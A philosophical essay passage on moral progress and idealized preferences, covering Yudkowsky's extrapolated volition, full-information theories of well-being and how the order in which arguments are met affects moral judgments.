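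People also change their minds when nobody is trying to influence them. For *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants made 60 choices in each of three to five sessions over up to two weeks. The researchers repeated six of the choices in every session, and on average people changed their answers to these about 6–20% of the time. They were less consistent when the choice involved more trade-offs.

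The participants heard no arguments for either kidney patient, so it is unlikely that most of these changes were moral progress. Some participants changed more systematically, taking fewer of the patients' characteristics into account as the study went on. A participant might do this because she has worked out what matters, or because she has grown tired of the task. Keswani and colleagues conclude that people's choices alone don't reveal how or why their moral preferences changed.

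### Fixed lists and fixed questions

Many philosophers have defined moral progress by its content or function. Albersmeier explains that for Peter Singer it consists mainly in recognizing more beings as worthy of moral consideration, and for Philip Kitcher it consists in moral rules serving social order better. Singer's definition fits the abolition of slavery and the growth of women's rights. But commenters on *Whither Moral Progress?* debated whether people now give moral consideration to more beings, since modern people have stopped giving it to gods and the dead. One commenter replied that gods and dead people don't exist, so nobody has lost out. Whether moral consideration has expanded therefore depends on which beings exist as well as on whom people care about.

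Buchanan and Powell warn against measuring progress by any fixed list of norms that people now believe to be valid. People have often been wrong about morality, and the causes of their errors, such as bias and motivated reasoning, persist. If a planter in 1800 had defined progress as closer obedience to his own norms, he would have counted abolition as decline. Buchanan and Powell recommend treating every current account of progress, including their own, as provisional. They add that the warning applies at least as strongly to theories on which the valid norms are those that some idealized reasoning would produce. Actual reasoning is never ideal, and people can only guess how close theirs has come.

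Yudkowsky's theory is of this kind, but it fixes a question and leaves the answers open, so someone who accepts it can treat all her present norms as provisional. Buchanan and Powell say that their advice concerns what people can know and is compatible with unchanging facts about what progress is. Their warning therefore doesn't apply to the theory, as long as its followers don't confuse their current answers with the question.

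Buchanan and Powell also object to views on which the content of morality is fixed but unknown. They argue that some moral progress, such as acting from better motives, involves more than following norms more closely. This is a weaker objection to Yudkowsky, who never said that progress is only a matter of following norms.

The theory's openness makes it little help in recognizing progress. Buchanan and Powell, drawing on the philosopher Gerald Gaus, describe a similar difficulty for anyone who defines progress as movement toward an ideal society. An ideal that resembles the present probably shares its faults, but if the ideal is very different, nobody is in a position to know whether it would be good to live there. A description abstract enough to avoid both problems is too vague to guide anyone. "Whatever my starting point leads to" is too vague in the same way. Anyone who makes it specific,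 for example by saying that it leads to treating chimpanzees as people, is relying on her present opinions again.

Buchanan and Powell think that people can still judge a change by the conditions in which it happened. A new moral view is more trustworthy if the people who reached it had good information, heard other points of view, and guarded against predictable biases. Inequality is a powerful source of bias. Buchanan and Powell describe a letter, quoted by Alexis de Tocqueville, from an aristocratic woman in France before the Revolution to her daughter. She writes as a caring grandmother, then mentions with approval that a neighbour who led a local tax protest has been tortured to death on the wheel and that thirteen other protesters, also her neighbours, have been hanged. Inequality can also hide evidence against the beliefs that support it. If a society bars women from education, they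 have little chance to show what they can do, and everyday experience seems to confirm that they are incapable.

By this standard, Eleanor's change of mind is more trustworthy than the prison guard's. She changed after she began listening to the people she owned, while he changed as he grew used to his power over people who couldn't safely answer back. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy under threat, so how it changed is little evidence of progress, even for someone who thinks polygamy is wrong.

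These conditions fit Yudkowsky's theory because they let people respond to facts and arguments. But choosing the conditions also takes moral judgment. The French grandmother might have agreed that good information matters and still denied that the villagers had anything to teach her.

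## Knowing more, thinking longer, being who one wishes to be

Real people are never fully informed or free of bias, so an idealized verdict has to come from a mind we imagine. In his 2004 essay, Yudkowsky says we should consult the wishes we would have if we "knew more", "thought faster", "were more the people we wished we were" and "had grown up farther together".

Yudkowsky called this wording poetic. To use it, someone has to supply an idealization procedure, which is a specific way to carry out the improvement. The procedure starts with information about a person, which may be a complete record of her brain state or only a rough model of her mind. It changes something in that record or model and produces a conclusion about what the changed person would want. Calling a procedure an idealization does not guarantee that it improves the person. Yudkowsky jokes that someone could use the name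 for a procedure that replaces Fred with a potted plant and reads his wishes from the waving leaves.

### The four clauses

The example of Fred and the diamond illustrates "knew more". Fred wants the diamond but has a false belief about which box holds it. The procedure corrects only that belief, and its output is that he would ask for box B, because he still wants the diamond.

Yudkowsky later described this step more technically, in a comment on a post by Luke Muehlhauser and crazy88. A machine would build a model that predicts a man's decisions, separate his beliefs from his values, substitute its own more accurate beliefs, and run the model again. If the man is about to drink bleach that he mistakes for water, the altered model will choose water. Yudkowsky only assumes that we can separate beliefs from values, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that we can't work out how from behaviour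 alone.

Some people also don't want to know more. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith imagines someone with little interest in the truth who would alter his own mind, if he could, to stop inquiring and keep his comforting falsehoods. If the procedure gives him the facts, it overrides one of his wishes at the first step.

"Thought faster" covers a person who learns nothing new about the world but whom the procedure gives more time to think. For example, she might plan to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week's thought, she would find a simple plan that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear, and she would prefer it. She can reach this conclusion from the beliefs and wishes she already has, much as someone who knows how many pebbles lie along each side of a rectangle can work out the total.

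Yudkowsky "arbitrarily" stretches the phrase to cover thinking smarter, with more computing power or more neurons. This is a much bigger change than having more time to think. After an extra week, the woman can explain the teddy bear to her earlier self, but with ten times as many neurons, she might be unable to explain her plan at all. She might also talk herself into a worse plan by thinking more. Arbital's version of the clause guards against this by making her better at judging whether arguments are valid, as well as able to consider more of them.

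Under the clause about being "more the people we wished we were", the procedure changes a person's desires. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to murder Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and has to be stopped, but in fact he simply hates Steve and has rationalized the rest. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to grow into a "celestial being of pure energy" who hates nobody. The procedure predicts that his wish to be free of hatred would grow stronger over the years, even after he learned that celestial beings are a myth. It then reduces the hatred and finds that Fred would be horrified at having wanted to kill. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

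He suspects that if people could routinely edit their own minds, we would regard Fred's regret after such an edit as we regard his regret at opening the wrong box. ​

But the two can differ. Suppose Fred's neighbour is kind but admires ruthlessness and wishes he felt less pity. The same steps would reduce his pity, and he would then look back on his kindness with contempt, though he had not been wrong about any box. The clause makes people better only if they wish to be better. Arbital concedes that the clause raises questions about which parts of a person should control the others. Carlsmith asked the same question about Harriet's sadistic desire and her wish to be rid of it.

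The phrase "had grown up farther together" adds other people to the procedure. It works out how people would influence one another over years of shared life, and what each person would then wish. This is more realistic than imagining each person making every decision alone, and Yudkowsky also hopes to capture the social forces that make people nicer. But company can make people worse. Betty, who took up a cause to impress her friend Beatrice, might only become more of a follower if the two grew up farther together. Yudkowsky allows the procedure to leave out influences that are not worth following, such as a search for the most appealing trash-talk television show, but this requires someone's standard for which influences those are.

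The essay adds that the procedure should itself be one that people would want. The procedure first determines whether Fred wants a particular desire to count, then works out what follows from the desires he wants counted. It may also rewrite or replace itself if people would wish it to.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky proposed three measures of how far to trust the result, and admitted that they were ad hoc.

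Spread is the unpredictability of what a person would want. If there is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, and nobody can work out whether you will, your volition about the banana has spread. Muddle is self-contradiction. You are muddled if you would not want a banana once you had one, but would complain if you didn't get one. You can be muddled and still be completely predictable, since we may be certain that you will complain either way.

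Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now, and how firm the steps toward it were. At a short distance, she would readily agree once she heard the explanation, as Fred would about box B. At a medium distance, she would need long education and argument before the conclusion seemed obvious. Yudkowsky puts Fred's change of heart about Steve at this distance. At a long distance, she would find the conclusion incomprehensible, which is different from outrageous.

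To illustrate a great distance, Yudkowsky makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what code Fred would want a benevolent AI to have. Fred would need years of teaching before he could answer, and chance events during those years would lead him to write different programs. Yet some of his present wishes already apply. He would not want anyone to fill the solar system with paperclips, though he may not know what a solar system or a paperclip is.

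The wish to be a better person can increase spread, because someone who hasn't decided what kind of person to become has also left thousands of smaller decisions open. It can also reduce spread. Someone who can't choose between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if she were nicer.

Yudkowsky thinks that people who want to help a friend, Fred, should extrapolate only a short distance from what he wants now. If Fred has heard their argument and still disagrees, they should accept his decision, because people are bad at predicting one another and too eager to interfere for somebody else's good. Yudkowsky notes that society makes exceptions, such as for parents and their children.

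Yudkowsky suggested that a powerful machine should instead make it easier for our far-future selves to forbid things than to command them. Suppose there is an 80% chance that those selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive could understand. He doubts that this would justify encouraging people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but thinks it would probably justify stopping them from destroying existing cheesecakes.

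A command usually closes off more of the future than a veto does. If there are a hundred possible futures, vetoing one leaves ninety-nine open, while commanding one leaves only that one. So if the distant self is mistaken, a veto rules out at most one good future, but a command may rule out many. Yudkowsky therefore wanted commands to need more agreement than vetoes, and to lose force faster as distance, spread and muddle increased. The wording of an instruction doesn't matter. "Never let anyone leave Earth" sounds like a veto, but it would close off so many futures that it should need about as much support as a command.

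He had second thoughts within two days, and left them in the essay. He feared that the rules would create so much inertia that people could hardly ever agree to a large improvement on what the programmers had first built. He demoted the rules to possible features of a later system, to be included at the start only if they didn't get in the way. The worry seems justified, because a rule that favours caution may also protect practices that seem harmless now but will horrify later generations, as slavery horrifies us. He wanted idealization to expose such practices, and his candidates include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school.

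### Observers and advisers

Philosophers imagined improved minds long before 2004. In 1874, Henry Sidgwick considered the idea that a man's future good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw all the consequences of his possible actions. The motive for this idea is clear from an example in Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), in which a woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart but doesn't know that they are incompatible.

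Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that an act is right if any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. According to a reference page from EPFL, a Swiss university, this observer knows every nonmoral fact, can perceive or imagine everything, and is disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal. Firth limited the observer's knowledge to nonmoral facts because a definition of "right" would be circular if it relied on an observer who already knew what was right. Jason Kawall explains that in theories of this kind, an act is right because the observer would favour it, so the observer isn't detecting a rightness that was already there.

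In 1979, Richard Brandt proposed testing desires one at a time through a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly confronts a desire with the relevant facts, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time, without anyone making value judgments. The desire is rational if it survives. A smoker's craving would be irrational if it faded after she had pictured lung disease clearly enough and often enough.

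Peter Railton gave his version in a 1986 essay, reprinted in *Facts, Values, and Norms* (Railton, 2003). He compares wanting something to finding sugar sweet, because each depends on facts about both the person and the thing. But people often want things only because they are ignorant or confused. So on his account, what is good for a person is what she would want her actual self to want if she were fully and vividly informed about herself and her situation and made no errors of reasoning. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025) retells his example of Lonnie, who is ill and wants milk, though clear liquids would help him. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids.

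Railton appeals to the advice a person's fully informed self would give her, because that self has different needs from hers. Muehlhauser and crazy88 give the example of someone who wants to see a film and ought to look up when it starts. Her informed self already knows the time and has no wish to look it up, but would want her to do so.

In *Dispositional theories of value*, Lewis (2009) defines a value as something "we would be disposed, under ideal conditions, to value". He holds that to value something is to desire to desire it, and that conditions are ideal when we have the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. On this account, someone who wonders whether a quiet life is a value should imagine it as fully as she can and see whether she then wants to want it.

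Lewis's paper first appeared in a symposium, *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989). In the same symposium, Michael Smith considers people who judge an act good but have no desire to do it because they are exhausted, ill or in despair. He calls this a failure of rationality, because a perfectly rational agent would be free of such interference. He later explained a person's reasons by what she would do, or would advise her actual self to do, if she were fully informed and perfectly rational.

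Yudkowsky's first two clauses have close counterparts in these theories, and Lewis's desire to desire resembles the wish to be a different kind of person. None of these definitions includes how people would change in one another's company. Firth's observer is not based on any particular person, while Yudkowsky starts from a particular person's mind, so he has to explain how the improved mind can still represent her.

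Zhuang raises this difficulty for Railton. Clear liquids are good for Lonnie as a means to health, so the adviser needs only medical facts. But suppose David is miserable in a foreign country and finds only boring news on the radio. He doesn't know about a music festival near his apartment. Would a fully informed David want the actual David to want to go, for the sake of the music itself?

Zhuang considers three answers. If only the informed David could tell us, the theory relies on a desire it can't explain, and seems circular. If we can tell because David already loves music, his good depends on his present state of mind, which Railton wanted it not to do. If we can tell because full information would turn David into a music lover, it is unclear why the actual David, who feels nothing for music, has any reason to go. Yudkowsky can accept the second answer, since he never claimed that what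 David should do is independent of David's mind. The third is a problem for him too, because several of his clauses can give people tastes they don't have now.

### Whether one mind could know every life

Three philosophers questioned whether anyone could have the full information that these theories require. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) called the approach "unworkable". Connie Rosati and Don Loeb published related criticisms in 1995. According to a review by Norlin (1995), Rosati took the theories to require that a person comprehend her situation and the various ways she might live, both intellectually and in imagination.

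Suppose Ruth is twenty and could enter a closed convent or become a touring musician. Her adviser has to know what each life would be like for her. According to Muehlhauser and crazy88, Sobel's argument depends on the claims that nobody can judge certain lives without experiencing them and that experiencing one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias.

The adviser could live the lives one after another. If she tours first, she enters the convent remembering crowds and hotel rooms, so she learns what the convent is like for a retired musician. But Ruth would enter it at twenty, having seen almost nothing of the world. If the adviser starts with the convent, she can't learn what touring is like for someone who was never a nun. Whatever the order, only the first life is sure to be the one Ruth would have lived.

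Amnesia seems to solve this. The adviser forgets each life before living the next and recovers all her memories at the end, so she experiences each life as Ruth would have. But Sobel objects that suddenly remembering a life from a very different point of view may be nothing like living it. What felt like peace in the convent may look like ignorance to someone who also remembers the tours. She would be judging both lives from a point of view that neither the nun nor the musician had.

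Sobel adds that the process might drive Ruth insane. We could require the adviser to stay sane, but perhaps anyone similar enough to Ruth to speak for her would go mad, so no suitable adviser would exist. Even a sane adviser might become so used to perfection that she thought the ordinary Ruth would be better off dead, as someone might think of her own life after a severe brain injury. Ruth's informed self at thirty may also disagree with her informed self at sixty, which leaves her with several advisers and no rule for choosing among them.

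Loeb stressed how long it would take to learn enough. If Ruth made only one two-way choice a year for sixty years, she would have 2⁶⁰ possible lives, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁸. An adviser who lived all of them, at eighty years each, would need more than six billion times the present age of the universe. We can't shorten the task by counting only the facts known to science in Ruth's day. A sailor with scurvy, for example, needed fruit before anyone understood why. Loeb argued that limiting the facts in this way would make what is good for Ruth depend implausibly on when she lived.

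Defenders can reply that an idealized mind need not be slow or fragile. Loeb answered that such a mind would break the laws of human psychology. The defenders' reply may still save the idea of full information, since physics could allow minds that human psychology doesn't, but it makes the adviser less like Ruth.

Rosati questions the adviser's authority. Norlin reports her view that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, explains that Rosati thinks these theories identify a person with her current motives, and so can't properly address what kind of person to be. Ruth might be unsuited to the convent now but wish to become someone suited to it. Beaulieu answers that such ideals are among a person's motives, so the theory can include them. This is close to Yudkowsky's clause about the people we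 wish we were. Beaulieu also thinks that a mind with enough memory could appreciate very different points of view, and that Rosati hasn't shown full information to be incoherent.

Another reply is that people can judge a life without experiencing it. Anton Tupa argued in a 2006 dissertation that knowing facts about a life could be enough, because knowing what something is like is not itself an evaluation of it. This is plausible for easy comparisons, since Ruth doesn't have to spend a year in a dungeon to know that she would rather tour. It is less plausible for the convent, because much of what she wants to know is how the silence would feel.

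Muehlhauser and crazy88 suggest imagining many versions of Ruth, who start at different ages and develop along different paths, and appointing some of them to a parliament where they vote and make trades. No version needs amnesia, and the vote produces a single answer. But no member would have lived every life, so they might all misjudge the lives they hadn't lived. If most of Ruth's possible lives would drive her insane, a randomly chosen parliament would consist mostly of insane Ruths. Even in a parliament of sane Ruths, the members might still think that the ordinary Ruth would be better off dead.

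Muehlhauser and crazy88 accept these flaws because they treat idealization as a way for a machine to find out with reasonable accuracy what Ruth values, and such a method can be useful despite small errors. Sobel was criticizing theories that use idealization to define her good, and a definition can't be slightly wrong about what it defines. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for a machine can therefore survive objections that threaten his later theory of what "right" means. On that theory, if no coherent extrapolation of Ruth could compare the convent with the tours, she would have no right answer to approximate. A defender could accept this for a few close comparisons, much as we accept that some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not, but it would be a serious loss if most important choices were like Ruth's.

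### A self the size of a galaxy

Carlsmith sees the appeal of full information. It prevents mistakes like Alfred's about his robot puppy. And if there are no independent truths about value, someone who knows every fact has nothing left to learn that could guide her decision, so she has no reason to put it off. But he thinks philosophers treat the requirement too casually, as if an ordinary person could meet it after a few modest improvements. A being with full information would need vastly more memory than any human, and the ability to represent things that no human can. He imagines a version of himself with an optimally designed brain the size of a galaxy, which he calls "galaxy Joe".

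Galaxy Joe shows Carlsmith his ideal world. Enormously complex patterns of light bounce off tiny mirror-like machines that seem in some strange sense to be flowing. The machines are computing something humans have no concept for. Galaxy Joe says it is a little like happiness, and offers an analogy with abstract jazz. When Carlsmith asks whether it is conscious, Galaxy Joe says the closest short answer is no.

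Carlsmith imagines that he can create either the world galaxy Joe prefers or one full of happy puppies playing in the grass. He understands what is good about the puppies, but galaxy Joe gravely tells him that choosing them would be a ridiculously severe error. In this scenario, Carlsmith would agree if he went through the process that produced galaxy Joe. He still can't tell whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious that he himself can't, or has become an alien who happens to have started out as Joe Carlsmith.

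Under Yudkowsky's early rules, this command would carry little weight because it comes from a very long distance. If galaxy Joe had only asked Carlsmith not to smash some mirrors, the rules would favour listening to him. The rules guide what a cautious machine does, but they don't settle whether galaxy Joe is right.

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives a reason to limit what such advisers can recommend. My informed self can't reasonably want me to have a desire that would be irrational for me to have, or one that I have no rational way to acquire. Its recommendation therefore can't rest on information that it has no reliable way to convey to me. On this view, galaxy Joe can't reasonably want Carlsmith to want the mirrors. The limit would protect people from incomprehensible advice, but some of that advice may be good. For example, parents are right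 to have a toddler vaccinated even though she can't understand the reasons.

Another restriction comes from the idea behind theories that base a person's good on her desires. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* says the goals by which we judge her life must not be "completely alien" to her own. The mirrors look completely alien to Carlsmith, but he can't rule out that they satisfy something he already cares about, in a form he can't recognize. Hunter-gatherer Fred might find a hospital equally strange, though it would serve his wish to keep his children alive.

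Carlsmith trusts a smaller idealization more. He sometimes imagines a ghost of himself that has unlimited patience, can go anywhere in space and time, and can replay history with changes. The ghost sees other people's lives vividly and knows what his actions really cause. But it is not much more intelligent than he is, and can't understand anything that his own brain couldn't. If it told him not to do something, he would be inclined to listen. The ghost has much of the knowledge described in Yudkowsky's first clause, but not the extra neurons Yudkowsky added to the second. It doesn't have full information, because it hasn't proved every theorem or considered every argument.

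Carlsmith tests the larger idealization by asking what an ant or a rock would value if it had full information. We could in principle build a godlike mind starting from either, but few people would think that this mind knew what the rock truly valued. He compares the question to asking whether he would be rotten if he were an egg. A dog is a harder case. If you were deciding whether to put down your dog Fido, should you ask a galaxy-sized mind that used to be Fido?

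Small improvements make sense for dogs. Fido struggles when the vet brings out a needle, but we can reasonably say that he would want the injection if he knew it would stop the pain. This corrects the same kind of mistake Fred made and keeps a wish Fido already has. But to consider whether his life is still worth living, Fido would need ideas of death and of the future, and a way to weigh one against the other. Those abilities would largely determine his answer, and whoever designed the improved Fido would have to choose them.

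Carlsmith asks what, if anything, makes humans different. One possible answer is that people have wishes about what kind of mind to become. As far as anyone knows, Fido doesn't wish to be wiser, but Fred hopes to become someone who hates nobody, and he keeps that hope after he stops believing in celestial beings. That hope gives an improved Fred some claim to speak for him about Steve. Galaxy Joe has much less authority about the mirrors, because wishing to be wiser doesn't mean wishing for everything a wiser mind might want.

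## Whether idealization gives one answer

Even if an improved Fred can speak for Fred, there may be more than one improved Fred. How people respond to an argument often depends on what they have heard before, so two copies of Fred could hear the same arguments in different orders and settle permanently on different conclusions. Philosophers call this path dependence.

Chappell raised the problem in 2008, objecting that Bob's conclusion might depend on which correction Bob heard first. Chappell thought that if Bob would then keep that conclusion whatever else he heard, there would be no fact about which conclusion belonged to Bob's original morality. He imagined that such cases were very common. If so, there are probably no facts about what anybody's morality requires.

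In the discussion of *Morality Isn't Logical*, Dai said that a careful method of reasoning must at least give the same results regardless of a person's mood or the order in which she meets the arguments. Mathematical proof passes this test, but Dai doubted that anyone had shown that moral thinking does.

Full information may not remove the problem. *On the limits of idealized values* gives an example of how people ordinarily pick up their values. You meet Suzy, who loves the Stoics, is into cryptocurrency and is about to start a medical residency. You move to Delaware with her, read Seneca and start spending time with libertarians. If you had met someone else, you might now care about other things. Even a person who eventually has every experience and reads every book must do so in some order, and Carlsmith suspects that the order could still determine which values she ends up with.

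In a 2008 comment on *Morality as Fixed Computation*, Yudkowsky accepted that idealization could give more than one answer. He wrote that humans don't start out very coherent, so hearing things in different orders might send them into "distinct attractors", meaning states a mind stays in once it reaches them. This is awkward for a theory on which "right" refers to the result of one calculation. If a person's starting point leads to several results, "right" could refer to any of them.

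### Two arguments in two orders

Suppose Iris is wondering how much a fish's pain matters compared with equally intense human pain, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (just as much). She starts at 0.5. When she hears an argument, she adopts its conclusion if it is within 0.3 of her current view, and otherwise dismisses it as absurd. Argument A concludes that the right figure is 0.75, and argument B concludes that it is 0.25.

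If Iris hears A first, she moves to 0.75, because A's conclusion is 0.25 away from her view. B's conclusion is then 0.5 away, so she dismisses it. If she hears B first, she moves to 0.25 and dismisses A. Hearing both arguments again changes nothing in either case. The two versions of Iris start with the same view, judge arguments by the same rule and have the same information, but they disagree permanently.

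A third argument, C, which concludes 0.5, would let Iris move away from 0.75 or 0.25, but she still wouldn't settle on an answer. Both views are close enough to 0.5 for her to accept C, and once she is back at 0.5 she can accept A or B again. If she keeps hearing the three arguments in random order, she will move among the three views forever and spend about a third of her time at each, so the opinion she ends up with depends on when she stops.

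Order would still matter if Iris were more open-minded. If she accepted any conclusion within 0.5 of her own, she would believe whichever of A and B she heard last. Order matters because she compares each argument only with her current view. If she remembered every conclusion and averaged them, she would end up at 0.5 whichever of A and B came first.

Averaging is harder with real moral arguments, because some of them change how a person judges the others. Someone who has accepted the argument that strong feelings are a poor guide to ethics may be unmoved by a film about fish farms. If she had seen the film first, she might have rejected the argument.

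### Experiments with runaway boxcars

The best-known evidence that order affects moral judgment comes from the trolley problem. In one version, Switch, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and you can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In another, Push, you can save the five only by pushing a heavy man into the boxcar's path. Many people accept diverting the boxcar, but most think it wrong to push the man.

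Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave pairs of cases like these to professional philosophers and two comparison groups, and varied the order. Order affected all three groups by similar amounts. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, writes that people who saw Push first tended to condemn pushing the man and then flipping the switch as well, while those who saw Switch first tended to accept flipping the switch but still condemned pushing the man.

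The researchers then asked about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good outcome than as a foreseen side effect. The doctrine would justify treating Push and Switch differently. Among philosophers, 62% of those who had seen Switch first endorsed the doctrine, but only 46% of those who had seen Push first did. When the researchers also varied the order of a second pair of cases, the figures were 70% and 28%. By then every philosopher had read all the same cases, so the same information led to different conclusions, as in Chappell's example.

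The follow-up gave philosophers a better chance to resist bias. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman surveyed 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated Switch and a case of more direct killing, either Push or a version in which a lever opens a trapdoor under the victim. The researchers told half the participants to think of arguments on both sides and of other versions of the case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the rest.

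| What the researchers measured | Switch first | Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of Switch, from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad) | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Participants who rated Switch and Push the same | 24% | 45% |
| Ethics specialists who rated their two cases the same | 26% | 56% |
| Philosophers who endorsed double effect, 2012 survey | 62% | 46% |
| Philosophers who endorsed double effect, later survey | 59% | 62% |

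A 4 on the scale means neither good nor bad, so seeing another case first moved the average judgment of Switch from slightly good to slightly bad. Philosophers shifted about as much as other academics. The researchers found no sign that the effect was smaller among people who reflected longer, claimed expertise on the trolley problem, or said they already had a stable opinion about it. Ethics specialists appear to have shifted more than other philosophers, but there were only 99 of them, and the difference may be due to chance.

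The last two rows of the table matter most for path dependence. An accidental effect on one rating may fade, but if it leads someone to adopt a principle, it will also influence their later judgments. The first survey found such an effect on endorsement of the doctrine of double effect. The second did not, but it can't rule one out, because only 66 of its philosophers took part under conditions close to the original and had not already heard of the earlier research.

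The follow-up also tested the effect of wording. In one case, a disease would kill 800 people, and participants chose between a safe program and a gamble with the same expected number of deaths. Among philosophers, 32% chose the gamble when the options were described in terms of people saved, and 79% did when they were described in terms of deaths. When participants then saw a similar case with the opposite wording, their choices were closer to an even split. Seeing both descriptions may have made them less susceptible to either, or they may just have repeated their first answer.

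Later work on wording is slightly more favourable to philosophers. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested five framing effects in a preregistered experiment. Framing affected both moral philosophers and laypeople. The effect was smaller among philosophers, but the difference was not statistically significant. In one case, a man could divert a shark from five swimmers toward a fisherman. Laypeople's answers depended on whether the question mentioned saving the swimmers or killing the fisherman, while philosophers' answers did not clearly depend on this. Horvath and Wiegmann conceded that even the result for laypeople would not be significant after correcting for multiple tests.

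### From minutes to years

People in these surveys thought about each case for a minute or two, without being given any arguments. Kauppinen's *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?* defends the usual methods of ethics against such studies, partly by questioning what expertise with thought experiments involves. Philosophers who write about the trolley problem may spend months comparing dozens of cases and answering critics. The surveys show that human judgments can change like Iris's after a single step, but they don't show that the changes last.

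A direct test would give two groups the same opposing arguments in different orders, let them think and talk for several months, and then ask for their views again. It would also need a third group that heard no arguments, because people's moral judgments change over time anyway, as they did in the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues.

The philosopher Mike Otsuka suggested, in a comment on Schwitzgebel's post, that the order in which philosophers met trolley cases may have shaped an academic debate. In one version of the trolley problem, the side track loops back toward the five, so the boxcar would hit them if the one person's body didn't stop it. Moral philosophers widely judge it permissible to divert the boxcar, but they first met this case in a paper by Judith Jarvis Thomson, who introduced it alongside the ordinary side track. Otsuka showed undergraduates a case like Push and then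 a looping case, before they had seen anything like Switch. By a show of hands, most of those with an opinion thought it wrong to kill the one person in either case. In an online survey, people who saw a looping case first were evenly split.

If Otsuka is right, two decades of expert discussion did not undo the influence of the case that came first. Schwitzgebel replied that he and Cushman had taken a preliminary look at published papers on the trolley problem and noticed no strong relationship between the order in which authors presented the cases and the views they reached. Neither a show of hands nor a preliminary look is strong evidence, but both concern the prolonged thought that matters for idealization.

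Schwitzgebel thinks the order effect arises partly because people want to be consistent, so those who have condemned pushing the man feel they ought to condemn flipping the switch too. Most accounts of idealization count consistency as an improvement, but someone who works hard at being consistent may extend an accidental first judgment to many more cases. When a reader asked whether telling philosophers about order effects would help, Schwitzgebel thought it might, but that it could also strengthen their wish for consistency and make the effect larger. He added that even if their answers became stable, they might be wrong.

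### Hopes for convergence

Longer reflection would lead idealization to one answer only if every acceptable path settled in roughly the same place. Carlsmith considers the hope that, past some point, further thinking would no longer change a person's conclusions. Even then, those conclusions could depend on the order in which the person met the arguments. Iris's conclusions stop changing after one argument, but she stops at 0.75 in one order and at 0.25 in the other.

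*Science-informed normativity* treats convergence as a matter of degree, and examines how far values converge or diverge as people replace old concepts with better ones. A new concept can change a person's values in a fairly definite direction. Suppose an egoist cares only about her own future pleasure, then becomes convinced that being the same person over time is a matter of degree. She can no longer care about her one future self, so if she is reasonable, she will start to care somewhat about anyone who is partly her.

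Other discoveries don't push toward one answer. Imagine a woman who makes large sacrifices to avoid coercing others. She comes to think of herself as made up of parts that care about different things, such as her career and her relationships. She then has to decide whether it is coercion when one part makes her feel so guilty that the others give in. She might decide that coercion only ever involves other people and go on forcing herself to be good. Or she might decide that it includes what she does to herself, and pressure herself less with guilt. Both conclusions seem reasonable, so the same discovery could lead her to either.

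Michael Smith, who explains a person's reasons by what she would want if she were fully informed and rational, makes the much stronger claim that all fully rational people would converge on the same desires. On his view, saying that there is a reason to rescue a drowning child implies that every fully rational person would want someone to rescue the child, whatever she wanted to begin with. If Smith is right, all the fully rational versions of one person must agree as well.

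Smith could say that Iris isn't fully rational, since she dismisses an argument just because its conclusion is far from her present view. That seems correct, but correcting that fault doesn't determine her answer. She could give A and B equal weight and settle at 0.5, or give A three times as much weight as B and settle at 0.625. Neither rule depends on the order of the arguments. Smith needs a reason why every rational person would weigh the arguments the same way. Carlsmith doubts that more information could supply one. If, as Hume thought, people can't work out what to want for its own sake from partial knowledge of the world, they can't work it out from complete knowledge either.

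Forethought also doubts that idealization gives one answer. Its 2025 essay compares moral reflection to a walk. Two people who leave the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after 10 metres but far apart after 100 miles. People have done very little moral reflection so far, so their present agreement is poor evidence that they would agree after much more. Forethought is mainly discussing agreement between people, which is harder to reach than agreement between versions of one person because people also start from different places.

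The comparison still applies to a single mind. Suppose two versions of Iris start at the same point on a much longer scale, and at each step separate coin tosses move each version up or down by one unit. They will typically be about 2 units apart after two steps, 10 after fifty and 100 after five thousand, so longer reflection makes her answer less definite. If both versions also move halfway toward the same fixed value before each toss, they will typically be only about 1.6 units apart, however long they continue.

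Forethought considers convergence more likely if moral facts exist, because they could lead people to the same conclusions. If they don't exist, it sees little reason to expect convergence. A person who had corrected her factual mistakes and inconsistencies would still have to decide how much to trust her intuitions over a simple theory, and how far from her present values she is willing to go. Forethought calls the tools of idealization "greatly underpowered" for the task. It expects advanced AI to let each person run billions of simulated reflections from different starting points, some lasting millions of years. That would show people how widely their possible conclusions vary, but it wouldn't make those conclusions converge.

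### What every order agrees on

Yudkowsky's suggestion doesn't require convergence. He proposed that a machine should search every possible order of the arguments, rather than look for one best path, then superpose the results and treat their coherence or incoherence as the person's extrapolated volition. Even twenty arguments have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, so in practice the machine would have to sample them.

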